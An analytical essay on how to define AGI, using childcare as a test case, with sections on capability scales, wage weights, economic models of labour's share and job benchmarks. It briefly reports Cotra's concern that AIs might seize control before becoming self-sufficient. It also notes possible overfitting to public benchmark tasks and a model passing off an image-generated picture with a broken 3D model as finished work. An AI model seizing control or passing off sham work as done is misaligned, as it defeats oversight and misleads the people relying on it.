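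Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, from AI as a tool to AI as a fully independent agent. They expected full independence to become likely only once general systems reached Level 4, which requires performance in the top 1 per cent. Babysitting is a counterexample of sorts, since a teenager who is reliable and knows when to phone the parents can mind a toddler unsupervised for an evening without being in the top 1 per cent at anything.

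Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, drop the percentiles and grade generality itself, which they say comes in degrees. Above a zero for systems that can't do anything, their scale has five steps:

1. The system has mastered one task, such as a single game.
2. It has mastered a family of similar tasks, such as board games.
3. It works across several domains that need different cognitive abilities.
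4. It works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
5. It can do every human cognitive task in every domain.

On this scale, AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, is rated 1 and ChatGPT-3.5 is rated 3. No individual person would reach 5. The scale also doesn't specify how well a system must do before it counts as working in a domain, so two graders could easily disagree about a system that is mediocre in many domains.

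Their scheme separates generality from three other properties: autonomy, the complexity of the goals a system can pursue, and "efficacy", meaning how much it can affect its surroundings. AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy despite being far narrower. The separation is useful for childcare because lacking arms lowers a system's efficacy but not its generality, while poor judgement about children would lower its generality.

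Another proposal compares machines with people who have a limited amount of time. *Towards better milestones for monitoring AI capabilities* quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who prefers a continuous spectrum of this kind. A machine might match what a person can do in ten minutes, for example, but not in a week. This suits tasks like writing a report or a computer program, which people do better with more time, but it suits childcare less well because a carer can't go back and redo what she got wrong.

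### Self-sufficient AI

One can forecast when a specific event will happen instead of grading systems. Cotra, who rejected the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI, tries to avoid the term and proposes "self-sufficient AI", meaning a population of AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power plants and robots that support it, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In January 2026 she thought this might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

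Much of the work Cotra's definition requires is physical. Robots would have to keep the power stations running and repair the buildings that house the chips. The AI population could grow for a while by making its software more efficient. After that, its robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power plants. When a material ran short, the AIs would have to find a substitute, and she expects they would eventually need science far beyond anything people know.

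The milestone is meant to depend on adoption as well as capability. If AI could run a power station but people still ran it, the AI population wouldn't yet be self-sufficient. Cotra counts this as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own work as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who expects otherwise disagrees with her about something important. She chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world, and AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain themselves would soon stop running too. But she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions, since AIs might seize control while people still did the physical work for them.

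In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee differ by 40 years on when AI will no longer need humans. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20. He doubts that today's robots come close to the human hand's sense of touch and fine control, and says a robot that needs repairs every week wouldn't pay for itself. He also argues that workers in Taiwan's chip factories know things about their machines that no textbook contains, and that even if robots did 99 per cent of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody would have to be there to do the rest. Cotra replies that robots are probably limited more by their minds than by their bodies, and that very capable AIs could learn the factory workers' knowledge in training or rediscover it by trial and error.

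This disagreement is much better than most disagreements about AGI because both of them know what they are forecasting. News about robot hands or repair costs should bring their forecasts closer together. But the milestone is less clear in practice than on paper, because the only conclusive test would be to remove all the people from the supply chain. Cotra expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are.

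She therefore suggests forecasting weaker versions too, such as an AI population that a thousand unskilled people could sustain by following instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks sustaining one would take tens of millions of people, but that AI could direct a society this way a decade or more before robots replaced the workers. This is the same arrangement as a machine directing a childcare worker.

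Cotra's milestone does not require childcare, because by definition there would be no children left. Robots that could repair a chip factory might well have hands good enough to dress a two-year-old, but they could still be unable to tell why she was crying.

### An agent that is never switched off

Every's *Toward a Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI to a growing child. A newborn depends on its parents for everything, a toddler can cope while a parent is on the phone, and over the years the periods of independence grow from seconds to hours. People are also leaving AI systems to work for increasingly long periods. Under this proposal, AGI arrives once it is worthwhile to keep an agent running continuously, when it has become "too valuable to shut off".

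Suppose an agent costs £2 an hour to run, and its owner has three hours of work a day for it, worth £60 in total. The agent is well worth having, but leaving it on for the other 21 hours costs another £42. That is worthwhile only if the agent finds useful work worth at least that much without being asked. The milestone is therefore a rough test of initiative, and probably of memory too, since an agent that forgot what its owner cared about would waste most of those hours.

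The result also depends on prices. If running the agent cost 10p an hour, it would need to find only £2.10 worth of extra work, and the same agent could become AGI because electricity got cheaper. A baby monitor, which is already worth leaving on all night, would also pass unless the test specified what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition. OpenAI emphasises that agents independently accomplish tasks for the user, while Anthropic emphasises language models that direct their own processes and use of tools.

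### One system on five scales

A system could be better at mathematics than any mathematician, do most other desk work about as well as a typical skilled adult, and still be unable to look after a two-year-old. It might have no body, and it might often miss signs that something is about to go wrong when it watches a playroom through a camera.

| Scheme | Result | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI | Competent AGI | Its desk work other than mathematics |
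| Degrees of generality | 4 out of 5 | Its poor judgement about children rules out 5 |
| Comparison with time-limited people | Unknown | How long a task it can do as well as a person |
| Self-sufficient AI | Not reached | It has no robots to maintain its power supply |
| Continuous agent | Probably reached | Whether further theorems are worth the running cost |

The system's mathematical talent matters most in the last row. If it were bad at all other desk work, it would drop to Emerging AGI on the grid and to 1 or 2 on the scale of generality. It might still be worth running day and night, so a pure specialist could count as AGI under the continuous-agent milestone.

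The reason the system fails at childcare affects only its score on the scale of generality. If it judged children well and merely lacked arms, it might reach 5 on that scale, provided it could do every other cognitive task. Its trouble with children makes no difference on the grid, where a level requires only most tasks, so even a superhuman system at Level 5 could in principle fail to notice when a child goes quiet.

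A parent considering hiring the system would find its original description more useful than any of these results. This supports those who would drop the AGI label and describe what a system can do instead.

### When somebody needs a yes or a no

Contracts and laws often can't work with degrees. Aguilera Briones argues that nobody can rule on a legal duty or a payment that depends on AGI until someone has fixed what the term means and who decides. Forecasters also need a definite outcome to tell whose prediction was right.

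These are good reasons to have a line, but the line doesn't have to mark general intelligence. A contract can name a date, as Microsoft and OpenAI eventually did, and a law can name the danger it is meant to prevent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tying policy to three capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system could threaten national security and still not count as AGI because it "cannot fold clothes or drive cars". A policy Anthropic published in 2023 similarly linked particular dangerous capabilities to the security measures each would require.

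A scale with six levels still has five thresholds, and people can argue about each of them. Morris and colleagues decline to say what share of tasks a system must pass to reach a level, though they expect it to be very high and probably below 100 per cent. Any fixed share can produce strange results. Suppose a system must meet a level's standard on 90 of 100 tasks to reach that level. System P is in the top 1 per cent on 89 tasks and just below the median on the other 11. System Q is at the median on 90 tasks and can't do the other ten at all. Under this rule, Q is a Competent AGI and P is only an Emerging one.

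Morris and colleagues would have developers publish a system's levels on different tasks, which would make it obvious that P is the better system. But a reader who has the full profile gains little from the overall level. Morris and colleagues also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is enough to show that the system is *not* AGI at some level. Telling when a toddler is in danger seems to be such a task. By that rule, the imagined mathematician might not be a Competent AGI, even though it passes the test of doing most tasks well.

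The levels also came without a benchmark. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up, says the field still lacks empirical grounding and offers a framework for evaluating systems across cognitive abilities. That should help graders agree on a system's profile of abilities, but they will still have to choose the boundaries between levels.

A milestone can also be precise and have little to do with intelligence. Bacteria, for example, are self-sufficient, having sustained their own population for billions of years without human help. Cotra can accept this, because she wanted to forecast a danger and never offered self-sufficiency as a measure of intelligence. But philosophers who want to know whether a machine has a mind as general as ours would learn very little from that milestone, and replacing AGI with a set of practical milestones leaves their question unanswered.

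For people who have to make decisions, it seems right to replace the single threshold with more specific questions. Cotra recommends different milestones for different purposes, and Toner advises anyone who expects a great change to name the event that would cause it and explain why. Someone worried about permanent job losses might watch for AI that adapts as well as people do, while someone worried about our moral duties to machines might watch for signs of consciousness. An authority that licenses robot nannies would want to know the rate of serious harm per hour in homes the robot has never seen, and could ignore its ability in number theory.

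This leaves the question of who chooses the milestones. Aguilera Briones asks who wrote a criterion, who certifies that a system has met it and who may revise it, and there are more of these questions to answer when every decision has its own criterion. A company that sets its own milestones could choose ones it expects to reach late, or redefine them when they become inconvenient.

A list of milestones also covers only the tasks its compilers foresaw. People ask how general a system is, even if only vaguely, partly to guess how it will handle tasks nobody listed, and a babysitter may face several of these in an afternoon.

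## How to weigh the work: what childcare counts for, and when

A definition of AGI based on work needs only a weight for childcare, not a list of everything that might happen while babysitting. Official statistics on employment and pay provide that weight, which is close to zero in the United States.

### Childcare's share of American wages

In May 2025 the United States had 518,910 childcare workers with average pay of $35,030 a year, or about $18.2 billion in total, according to Wagedex's *Childcare Worker Salary*, which uses government data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 155.5 million jobs with average pay of $69,770, a total of $10.85 trillion. Childcare workers make up 0.33 per cent of the workforce but earn about 0.17 per cent of all wages, so if work is weighted by wages, an hour of childcare counts for about half as much as an average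 hour of work. There are 45 per cent more lawyers than childcare workers, but by this measure lawyers' work counts for almost eight times as much in total.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not count preschool teachers as childcare workers. Adding them raises childcare's share of wages from 0.17 to 0.36 per cent. The wage survey also leaves out the self-employed and people who work for private households, who must include a great many nannies and childminders. So 0.17 per cent is too low, but probably not by enough to matter. For paid childcare to reach even 1 per cent of wages, the missing carers would have to earn five times as much as all those counted in the 0.17 per cent.

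A system that could do every job except childcare would score 99.8 per cent on the work-share formula, so it would pass at a threshold of 50 or even 95 per cent. A 95 per cent threshold allows a system to fail at work worth $542 billion a year, 30 times what childcare workers earn. The system could also be useless as a preschool teacher, teaching assistant and home care aide and still pass, because these jobs and childcare together account for less than 3 per cent of all wages.

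Changing the weights does little to make paid childcare matter. The survey covers about 830 occupations, so if each counted equally, childcare would make up 0.12 per cent of the total, less than it does when they are weighted by wages. Paid childcare would matter only if the definition required a minimum standard in every common job as well as a high total. A defender of the work-based view could add that requirement, but a system could then fail because of childcare alone, and the defender would have accepted much of the view that one ordinary job can be a test.

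Domar aggregation gives a respectable reason to use wage weights anyway. ParrotRobot (2025) mentions this result in *ParrotRobot's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. Under fairly weak assumptions, a productivity gain in one sector raises the productivity of the whole economy in proportion to that sector's revenue. If wages are a fair guide to revenue, making childcare 10 per cent more productive would raise the whole economy's productivity by about 0.02 per cent.

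That calculation works for a small improvement but badly underestimates the loss of a whole occupation. If every paid carer stayed at home next Monday, many parents would have to stay at home too, and their employers would lose far more than 0.17 per cent of a day's work. Wages also reflect how many people are able and willing to do a job. Almost any adult can mind a toddler, which is why childcare is interesting as a test and one reason it counts for so little in this calculation.

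### Counting what parents do

Parents do most of the work of looking after small children, and this work doesn't appear in payroll records. Anyone who wants to count it has to choose how many hours to include and what value to put on each hour.

Suppose the United States has roughly 20 million children too young to be left alone, and one parent looks after two of them at a time. A cautious estimate might count 40 hours of care a week, while a generous one would count all 168, because a sleeping parent still has to get up if the child cries. The price of each hour could be what it costs to hire a childcare worker, about $16.84, or what the parent might have earned in an average job, about $33.54.

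| What counts as childcare | Value per year | Share of all work counted |
|---|---|---|
| Childcare workers only | $18 billion | 0.17% |
| Childcare workers and preschool teachers | $39 billion | 0.36% |
| Childcare workers, and parents for 40 hours a week at a carer's wage | $369 billion | 3.3% |
| The same, at the average wage | $716 billion | 6.2% |
| Childcare workers, and parents day and night at a carer's wage | $1.5 trillion | 12% |
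| The same, at the average wage | $2.9 trillion | 21% |

The last four rows are rough illustrations and are somewhat too high. If parents' care counts, unpaid cooking, cleaning and care of the elderly should count too, which would increase the total and reduce childcare's share. Better data on hours would only partly narrow the wide range, because most of the difference comes from deciding what to count.

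These choices don't affect a threshold of 50 per cent, which a system could meet without doing any childcare in every row of the table, but they matter a lot at 95 per cent. At a carer's wage, a system that can do everything except childcare scores 96.7 per cent with the cautious hours and passes, but scores 88 per cent with the generous hours and fails. Anyone applying the 95 per cent threshold would first have to decide whether to count the hours when a parent is asleep as work.

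### Tractors and the base year

Weights also depend on the base year, because machines change both hours and wages.

Farming is the standard example. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and very few do now. Suppose farming is 55 per cent of all work in a country, and tractors, combine harvesters and milking machines take over 95 per cent of it. If work is weighted by its share in the base year, these machines do 52 per cent of the country's work, which is enough to meet a 50 per cent threshold for general intelligence.

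Using today's weights avoids this absurd result but gives the machines a score close to zero, because the former farmhands have become clerks and teachers, and the machines can do neither job. Any work that machines take over completely drops out of the score, because the formula counts only hours that people still work. If machines did all the work, no human hours would remain, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

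In *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, the AI researcher Julian Togelius (2024) objects to OpenAI's definition mainly because work stops being so valuable once a machine outperforms people at it, and people find something else to do. Someone living a thousand years ago could hardly have imagined a rheumatologist or a management consultant. Togelius finds it "preposterous" to claim that a technology would be better than us at work we invented in response to it. He adds that a language model sent back to the distant past, with a computer and a big battery, would be of little economic use because it couldn't milk cows or harvest wheat. He thinks the definition depends on a particular time and culture, and he concludes that AGI is a useless concept.

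Togelius's historical point is correct, but his conclusion seems too strong. People always had other work to turn to because a farmhand's children could train for jobs that a tractor couldn't learn, such as rheumatology. A machine that was educable in Nilsson's sense could learn the new jobs too, so Togelius's argument assumes that future machines will lack this ability, as past ones did. Restrepo, an economist discussed below, defines AGI as the ability to do all valuable work, including whatever people turn to next.

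ParrotRobot criticized OpenAI's wording on similar grounds but tried to fix it. ParrotRobot takes the most natural reading to be that AI could still do more than half of the valuable work *after* the economy had adjusted. Payments for AI would then be more than half of national income, and wages much less than half. Farm machinery fails this test because the world now spends very little on it compared with everything else.

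A commenter called robo preferred weighting work by today's values. If someone in 1800 could telephone 2025 and ask what share of the economy goes on mechanised farm equipment, they would hear that it was tiny. The share that goes on top hats is also tiny, so the caller would conclude that neither was going to matter much to humanity. Robo worried about an AI that could do any remote job for almost nothing while human manual work remained valuable. Such an AI might not count as AGI under ParrotRobot's weights.

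ParrotRobot replied that people in that world wouldn't say they had AGI, because they would spend most of the day on work that AI couldn't do. With today's weights, though, 50 years of ordinary software could gradually automate half of today's tasks without anyone ever feeling that AGI had arrived.

Each of them is right about a different question. Old weights measure how much a technology has changed, which is what the caller from 1800 wanted to know, while current weights measure how much people can still do that machines can't. A general machine should do well on old work and also be able to learn new work, so one that scores high with old weights and low with new ones is probably a specialised machine, like a tractor. A workable criterion could fix the base year at, say, 2025 and separately require the system to learn a sample of jobs that didn't exist then. That would meet most of Togelius's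 objection, but childcare is a very old job, so its weight would stay at 0.17 per cent.

### When other work becomes 99 times cheaper

If machines get good at everything except childcare, the weight of childcare might grow enormously, or not at all. Suppose people spend $99 on other work for every $1 they spend on childcare. Machines then make the other work 99 times cheaper but can't do any childcare.

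People may want other work and childcare in fixed proportions. The old quantity of other work now costs them 1 unit, the same as the old quantity of childcare, so childcare would become half of their spending. If they used the remaining 98 units to buy more of both in the same proportions, they would spend 50 units on each. That would take 50 times as many carers, but many people will be looking for new jobs.

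People might instead keep dividing their money as before. They would then spend 99 units on other work and get 99 times as much of it. Childcare would stay at 1 per cent of spending, and the number of carers wouldn't change.

These are two cases of a more general rule. Economists measure how readily people replace one thing with another by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. When the price of other work falls to 1/99, spending on it relative to childcare changes from 99 to

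$$99 \times \left(\frac{1}{99}\right)^{1-\sigma} = 99^{\sigma}$$

and childcare's share of all spending becomes $1/(1 + 99^{\sigma})$.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | What it means | Childcare's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed proportions | 50% |
| 0.5 | People substitute a little | 9.1% |
| 1 | Constant shares of spending | 1% |
| 2 | People substitute easily | 0.01% |

In every row, an hour of childcare becomes 99 times as expensive relative to other things. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Work that doesn't become more productive gets relatively expensive because employers have to raise wages to keep workers from leaving for better-paid jobs. Looking after a toddler takes about as much watching as it did in 1800, just as a string quartet still takes four players.

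How much of people's *spending* goes on the expensive work depends first on how easily they can replace it with something else. A hundred free phone calls can't replace a babysitter, which suggests a low elasticity. But parents can look after their own children, ask a grandmother or have fewer children, which raises the elasticity.

How much childcare counts also depends on what people want more of as they get richer. In *What will be scarce?*, Alex Imas describes how farming went from employing about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 to less than 2 per cent today. Americans eat no less than they did, but people can only eat so much, so they spent their extra income on other things. He cites a study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Childcare has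 a limit too, since a child can't use more than 24 hours of it a day, but rich parents can still buy more care per hour, for instance one carer for each child instead of one for eight.

This is a problem for a work-share criterion. A system that can do all work except childcare scores 99 per cent by the original weights. If the weights come from current spending and people want fixed proportions, the same system scores 50 per cent. The score halves, with no change in the system's abilities, because people want more childcare when they can afford it.

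### Restrepo's model

An income-share criterion doesn't require weighting tasks, because it uses only labour's share of national income. Patel gives the usual figure as about 60 per cent. It seems obvious that this share would collapse if machines could do everything.

The clearest argument that it would comes from Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*. In his model, people or computers can do each kind of work:

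$$X = L + \frac{Q}{\alpha}$$

Here $X$ is the amount of that work, $L$ is the amount people do, $Q$ is the computing power used on it, and $\alpha$ is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human work. For physical work, $Q$ also includes the energy and machinery that computers control. AGI means that $\alpha$ is finite for every kind of work, so a machine with enough computing power could do any of it, though the amount needed might be enormous. Restrepo also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

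He then divides work into two kinds. Work is a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep expanding unless people get more and more of it, or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Work is *supplementary* if it can stay fixed while everything else grows, and its price won't rise without limit. He suggests hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics as examples.

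Machines end up doing bottleneck work. If only people did some part of it, that part would stay roughly fixed while everything else expanded, and its price would rise until it was worth using computing power to do it. Some people may keep doing bottleneck work alongside the machines, and certain supplementary jobs may be left entirely to people.

Their wages don't fall to zero, since computing power is scarce and a person who works saves some of it. But nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to have a machine do the same thing. If $H$ is the computing power it would take to replace everyone's work, then

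$$\text{labour's share of income} \le \frac{H}{Q + H}$$

where $Q$ is now all the computing power in the economy. Suppose there are 100 workers, and replacing each would take one unit. With 100 units of computing power in the economy, labour's share is at most 50 per cent. With 900 units it is at most 10 per cent, and with 9,900 at most 1 per cent. Every worker could keep the same job at the same wage throughout. The share falls because the rest of the economy has grown around them.

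Restrepo shows that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could do better by separating from the rest of the economy and running the old one among themselves. He assumes that they wouldn't have to compete with machines for land or energy, and admits that this is a weakness, but thinks it is a limited one.

Neither of Restrepo's lists mentions childcare. In the example of the 99 units, it would be a bottleneck in at least the first three rows, because it either has to expand along with everything else or becomes more and more expensive. The machines in that example can't do childcare at any price, whereas Restrepo assumes machines that can. On his assumptions, if an hour of robot care cost as much as 40 units of other goods, parents would start to switch to it when human care reached that price, which would stop carers' wages from rising further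 and end the cost disease.

In his account of the transition, if computing power is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate certain tasks, the workers who do them may earn a large premium for a while. The premium disappears suddenly when someone finds the method. Carers could therefore be unusually well paid in the last years before a robot could replace them.

### Would parents pay for a person?

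Restrepo anticipates the objection that a machine can't supply the human touch. He replies that enough computing power could make up for whatever is lost, and asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked that touch. Few parents would, but a healthy two-year-old with nothing to do may need company rather than the correct diagnosis a sick child needs, and it is less obvious that more computing power can make up for the lack of a person in that case.

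Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thinks many services are like that. He groups them in a "relational sector", where the person who provides the service is part of what customers pay for. His examples include childcare workers. As machines make ordinary goods cheap, he expects people to spend more on such services. He says labour's share could well shrink, but not to zero. The services he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

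Some of his evidence comes from shops and households. Starbucks tried running its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per store. The richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for things like restaurant meals and education. EIG's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* points out that bars still pay bands, even bad ones, a century after the invention of the player piano.

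His experiments also found that people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, wouldn't be able to get it. In a study of art prints, being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made work but only 21 per cent to the value of work made with AI.

The experiments are ingenious but have little bearing on babysitting, because most parents want a carer who will be kind to their child and keep him safe, not one whom other families can't have. Their preference for people should weaken once robots have a good enough record if it comes from a belief that people are safer, but it could last indefinitely if they want another human being to be fond of their child. Nobody has measured how much each reason contributes. In Patel's interview, Imas says much the same about the whole sector and suggests asking customers what they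 would pay for the same service with and without a person.

Childcare is also a small part of the economy. Childcare workers earn 0.17 per cent of wages, and wages are about 60 per cent of income. If every other job disappeared and every parent insisted on a human carer at today's prices, labour's share of income would be about 0.1 per cent. To maintain labour's share, people would also have to prefer human workers in nursing, teaching, hospitality and many other jobs, or spending on childcare would have to grow several hundredfold.

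### Trammell's and Cunningham's replies

The economist Phil Trammell begins by making the case for human services even stronger. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines people whose satisfaction from machine-made goods $K$ and human work $L$ is

$$u(K, L) = 10\,(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

Unlimited machine-made goods would give these people 10 points of satisfaction, and unlimited human services only 1. But they get tired of goods. If human work stays fixed at 1 while goods increase from 1 to 5 to 10, the share of their spending that goes to workers rises from 9 per cent to about 52 and then to 99. So even a very mild taste for human company could keep labour's share high. Trammell thinks standard models leave this out because they combine everything people consume into a single "output".

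But he doesn't expect it to happen, mainly because people keep inventing new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have reasoned that everyone would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people still spend almost nothing on singers, because they buy new inventions such as cars and smartphones. Trammell gives Coca-Cola as another example. Its original drink made up more than half of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up less than a fifth now, because other companies kept inventing new drinks. Advanced AI would presumably invent things faster than people do.

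Things other than workers will also stay scarce. Natural beaches, for instance, are in fixed supply, and countries may never feel they have enough weapons as long as their rivals have more. The owners of such things could take a growing share of income.

Trammell also argues that people may lose interest in human services because of the time they take. Listening to a human singer takes an evening that you could spend on something much better made by a machine, so at some point you might not go even if the ticket were free. This argument is much weaker for childcare, because a babysitter frees the parents' evening and it is the child who spends time with her. But he also cites work suggesting that the time children take helps explain falling birth rates, because raising a child is only about as much fun as it ever was while the alternatives keep improving. People who would never leave a toddler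 with a robot don't add to the demand for human carers if they decide not to have children.

Imas answers that the right comparison is a doctor, not a singer. In his example, machines have taken over the doctor's paperwork, but the doctor still sits with the patient and explains the diagnosis. A childcare worker could similarly leave the cleaning, cooking and record-keeping to machines and spend her whole day with the children. This comparison seems to fit most of the sector better than a ballerina or a singer does, and it makes the Mongolian example less damaging, since teaching and nursing have grown a great deal since the year 1000.

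Tom Cunningham isn't persuaded. In his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*, he argues that people have been giving up human-made things for machine-made ones for 200 years. They used to go to a local tailor and hear local musicians, and now they order from a catalogue and listen to recordings. Imas replies that most people gave up the tailor because they were poor and a factory shirt was cheap, and that they might go back once they are rich enough. That is possible, but Trammell notes that labour's share of income has fallen in recent American data. Although richer households spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive things, the effect of new technology outweighed their preferences.

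A taste for human services seems more likely to slow the fall in labour's share than to stop it, as Trammell concludes, though he told Patel that it could go either way. Childcare may well be one of the last services for which people insist on a person, because neither the inventiveness of machines nor the value of a parent's time gives parents much reason to replace a human carer.

Cunningham makes another point that matters more for the definition of AGI. If he is wrong about preferences and people keep paying for human teachers and therapists, that would affect how income is divided between workers and owners. But it would be weak evidence of what machines could do, and in his scenario the output of everything else would still double every year. AGI would not have arrived under an income-share criterion, even though the economy would be growing faster than ever before.

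### Labour's share as evidence

Labour's share of income has not tracked AI progress so far. According to Haver Analytics, it fell from 69 per cent to 61 in America between 2000 and 2022. Anyone who in 2000 had defined AGI as a fall of eight percentage points would have had to declare that it had arrived in 2022, when the best chatbots still struggled with school arithmetic. The fall may not be real, since Imas mentions research suggesting that it comes from changes in accounting. AI has improved enormously since then, but Haver finds no sign of a further fall due to AI in data up to early 2026.

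Trammell gives one reason why the share might hold up for a long time and then drop. Hardly anything is fully automated yet if you count the people who make the machines, and those who make the machines used to make them. Counted this way, capital accounts for only about half the value of even computers and electronics in the United States. As long as some step still needs a person, workers can keep earning a good part of the income from the whole chain of production.

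The example of the 99 units shows that labour's share of income may be a poor measure of what machines can do. Suppose machines do all the work except childcare, and their owners receive everything people spend on that work. Only carers earn wages, so labour's share of income equals childcare's share of spending. That share is 50 per cent if people want childcare and other work in fixed proportions, and 1 per cent if they keep their spending shares constant, even though the machines are identical in both cases and can't look after a child in either.

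| | Labour's share is high | Labour's share is low |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do almost all work, including childcare | Parents still want a person, and spend so much on human care and similar services that wages remain a large part of income | Robots look after most children. Some people still work as carers, but can't charge more than a robot would cost |
| Machines can't do childcare | People look after children because nothing else can, as in 2026. If other work became very cheap, childcare might take up half of all spending | People do all the childcare, but families spend only a small part of their money on it, and the owners of machines receive most of the rest |

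Under an income-share criterion, only the two cells on the right count as AGI, while under a definition based on what machines can do, only the two in the top row do. The definitions therefore agree only in the top right and bottom left cells. The United States is in the bottom left today. If wages fell to a small part of national income, official statistics would show it within months, but they might show no change if robots learned to look after children and parents went on hiring people.

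## Whether benchmark scores predict the ability to do a job

To measure what machines can do at work without relying on employment statistics, researchers test them on samples of that work. These benchmarks draw on paid work, as the work-based view requires, but they consist of fixed tasks with a scoring rule, like a test of cognitive ability. If a good score showed that a system could do the job, the work-based and benchmark-based views would differ much less.

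### Two samples of paid work

OpenAI built the benchmark GDPval from the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. It picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, and experts wrote 30 tasks for each. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote that meets World Health Organization standards. The tasks take professionals about seven hours on average. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains that experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and pick the better one or call it a tie. The usual headline figure adds the AI's wins and ties.

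*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects, most of them bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. A typical project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, but the average was 28.9 because some took more than 100. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work, and whether it is at least as good as the freelancer's. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate". Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy a checklist and still look unprofessional.

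A $50 logo counts as much as a $10,000 animation in the automation rate. Half the projects cost $200 or less, so a system that completed all of those and no others would score 50 per cent but earn at most about a sixth of the total value.

### From 2.5 to 41.3 per cent

Mazeika and colleagues note that the first GDPval paper already found that models performed nearly as well as humans on writing, web search and administrative tasks. On their own benchmark of freelance projects, the Remote Labor Index, the best AI agent completed 2.5 per cent of projects in October 2025. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71 per cent of GDPval tasks at its highest reasoning setting, but completed 2.5 per cent of Remote Labor Index projects at a medium setting.

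The freelance projects are longer, and most of them require pictures, sound or 3D models, whereas most GDPval tasks require documents. Brand and Burnham report that the early agents also had only one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised each draft. With this setup, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 per cent of the projects. Some of the improvement since 2025 must come from the extra time and tools, though newer models also did better than older ones when both had similar tools.

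*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the newest figures, which come from Anthropic's comparisons at the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, about twice the score of any other model in the comparison.

| Model | GDPval, public tasks | GDPval, Mercor's extended version | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 8.3% |
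| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | | | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | | | 41.3% |

The two middle columns come from Mercor, a company that sells AI evaluations and has written further tasks in the style of GDPval. All five models in its comparison score lower on the extended version, by 13 to 27 percentage points. Fable 5 comes last on the public tasks but first on the extended version, which suggests that the other models had become unusually good at the public tasks, perhaps through training on similar ones. The new tasks may also be harder.

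The change in the models' ranking matters more than the drop in scores for predicting performance at work. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Fable 5 on the public tasks, but Fable 5 did much better on both the extended version and the freelance projects. Two models are too few to prove much, but an employer who chose between these two by their public scores would have picked the one that did worse on the freelance projects.

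Scores also depend on who does the marking. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges about older AI models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 per cent, while human judges had given it 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 had supplied one client with an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator and the accompanying 3D model was a malformed block. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, something AI systems still do badly. The AI judge ranked the AI models in nearly the right order, so it was useful for comparing them but not for deciding whether to give one the work.

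### Work that is easy to put in a test

Both benchmarks leave out embodied work. GDPval draws on occupations with plenty of computer work, and the Remote Labor Index excludes photography that has to be done in person. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* also lists tutoring and customer service as exclusions, because they involve dealing directly with a client. Search-engine optimisation is also excluded because nobody can judge the result for months.

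These exclusions make sense in a benchmark that has to give every system the same problem and mark the answers soon afterwards, but they also make the sample unrepresentative in a way that probably favours machines. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so a score of 41.3 per cent doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3 per cent of remote work, let alone of all work.

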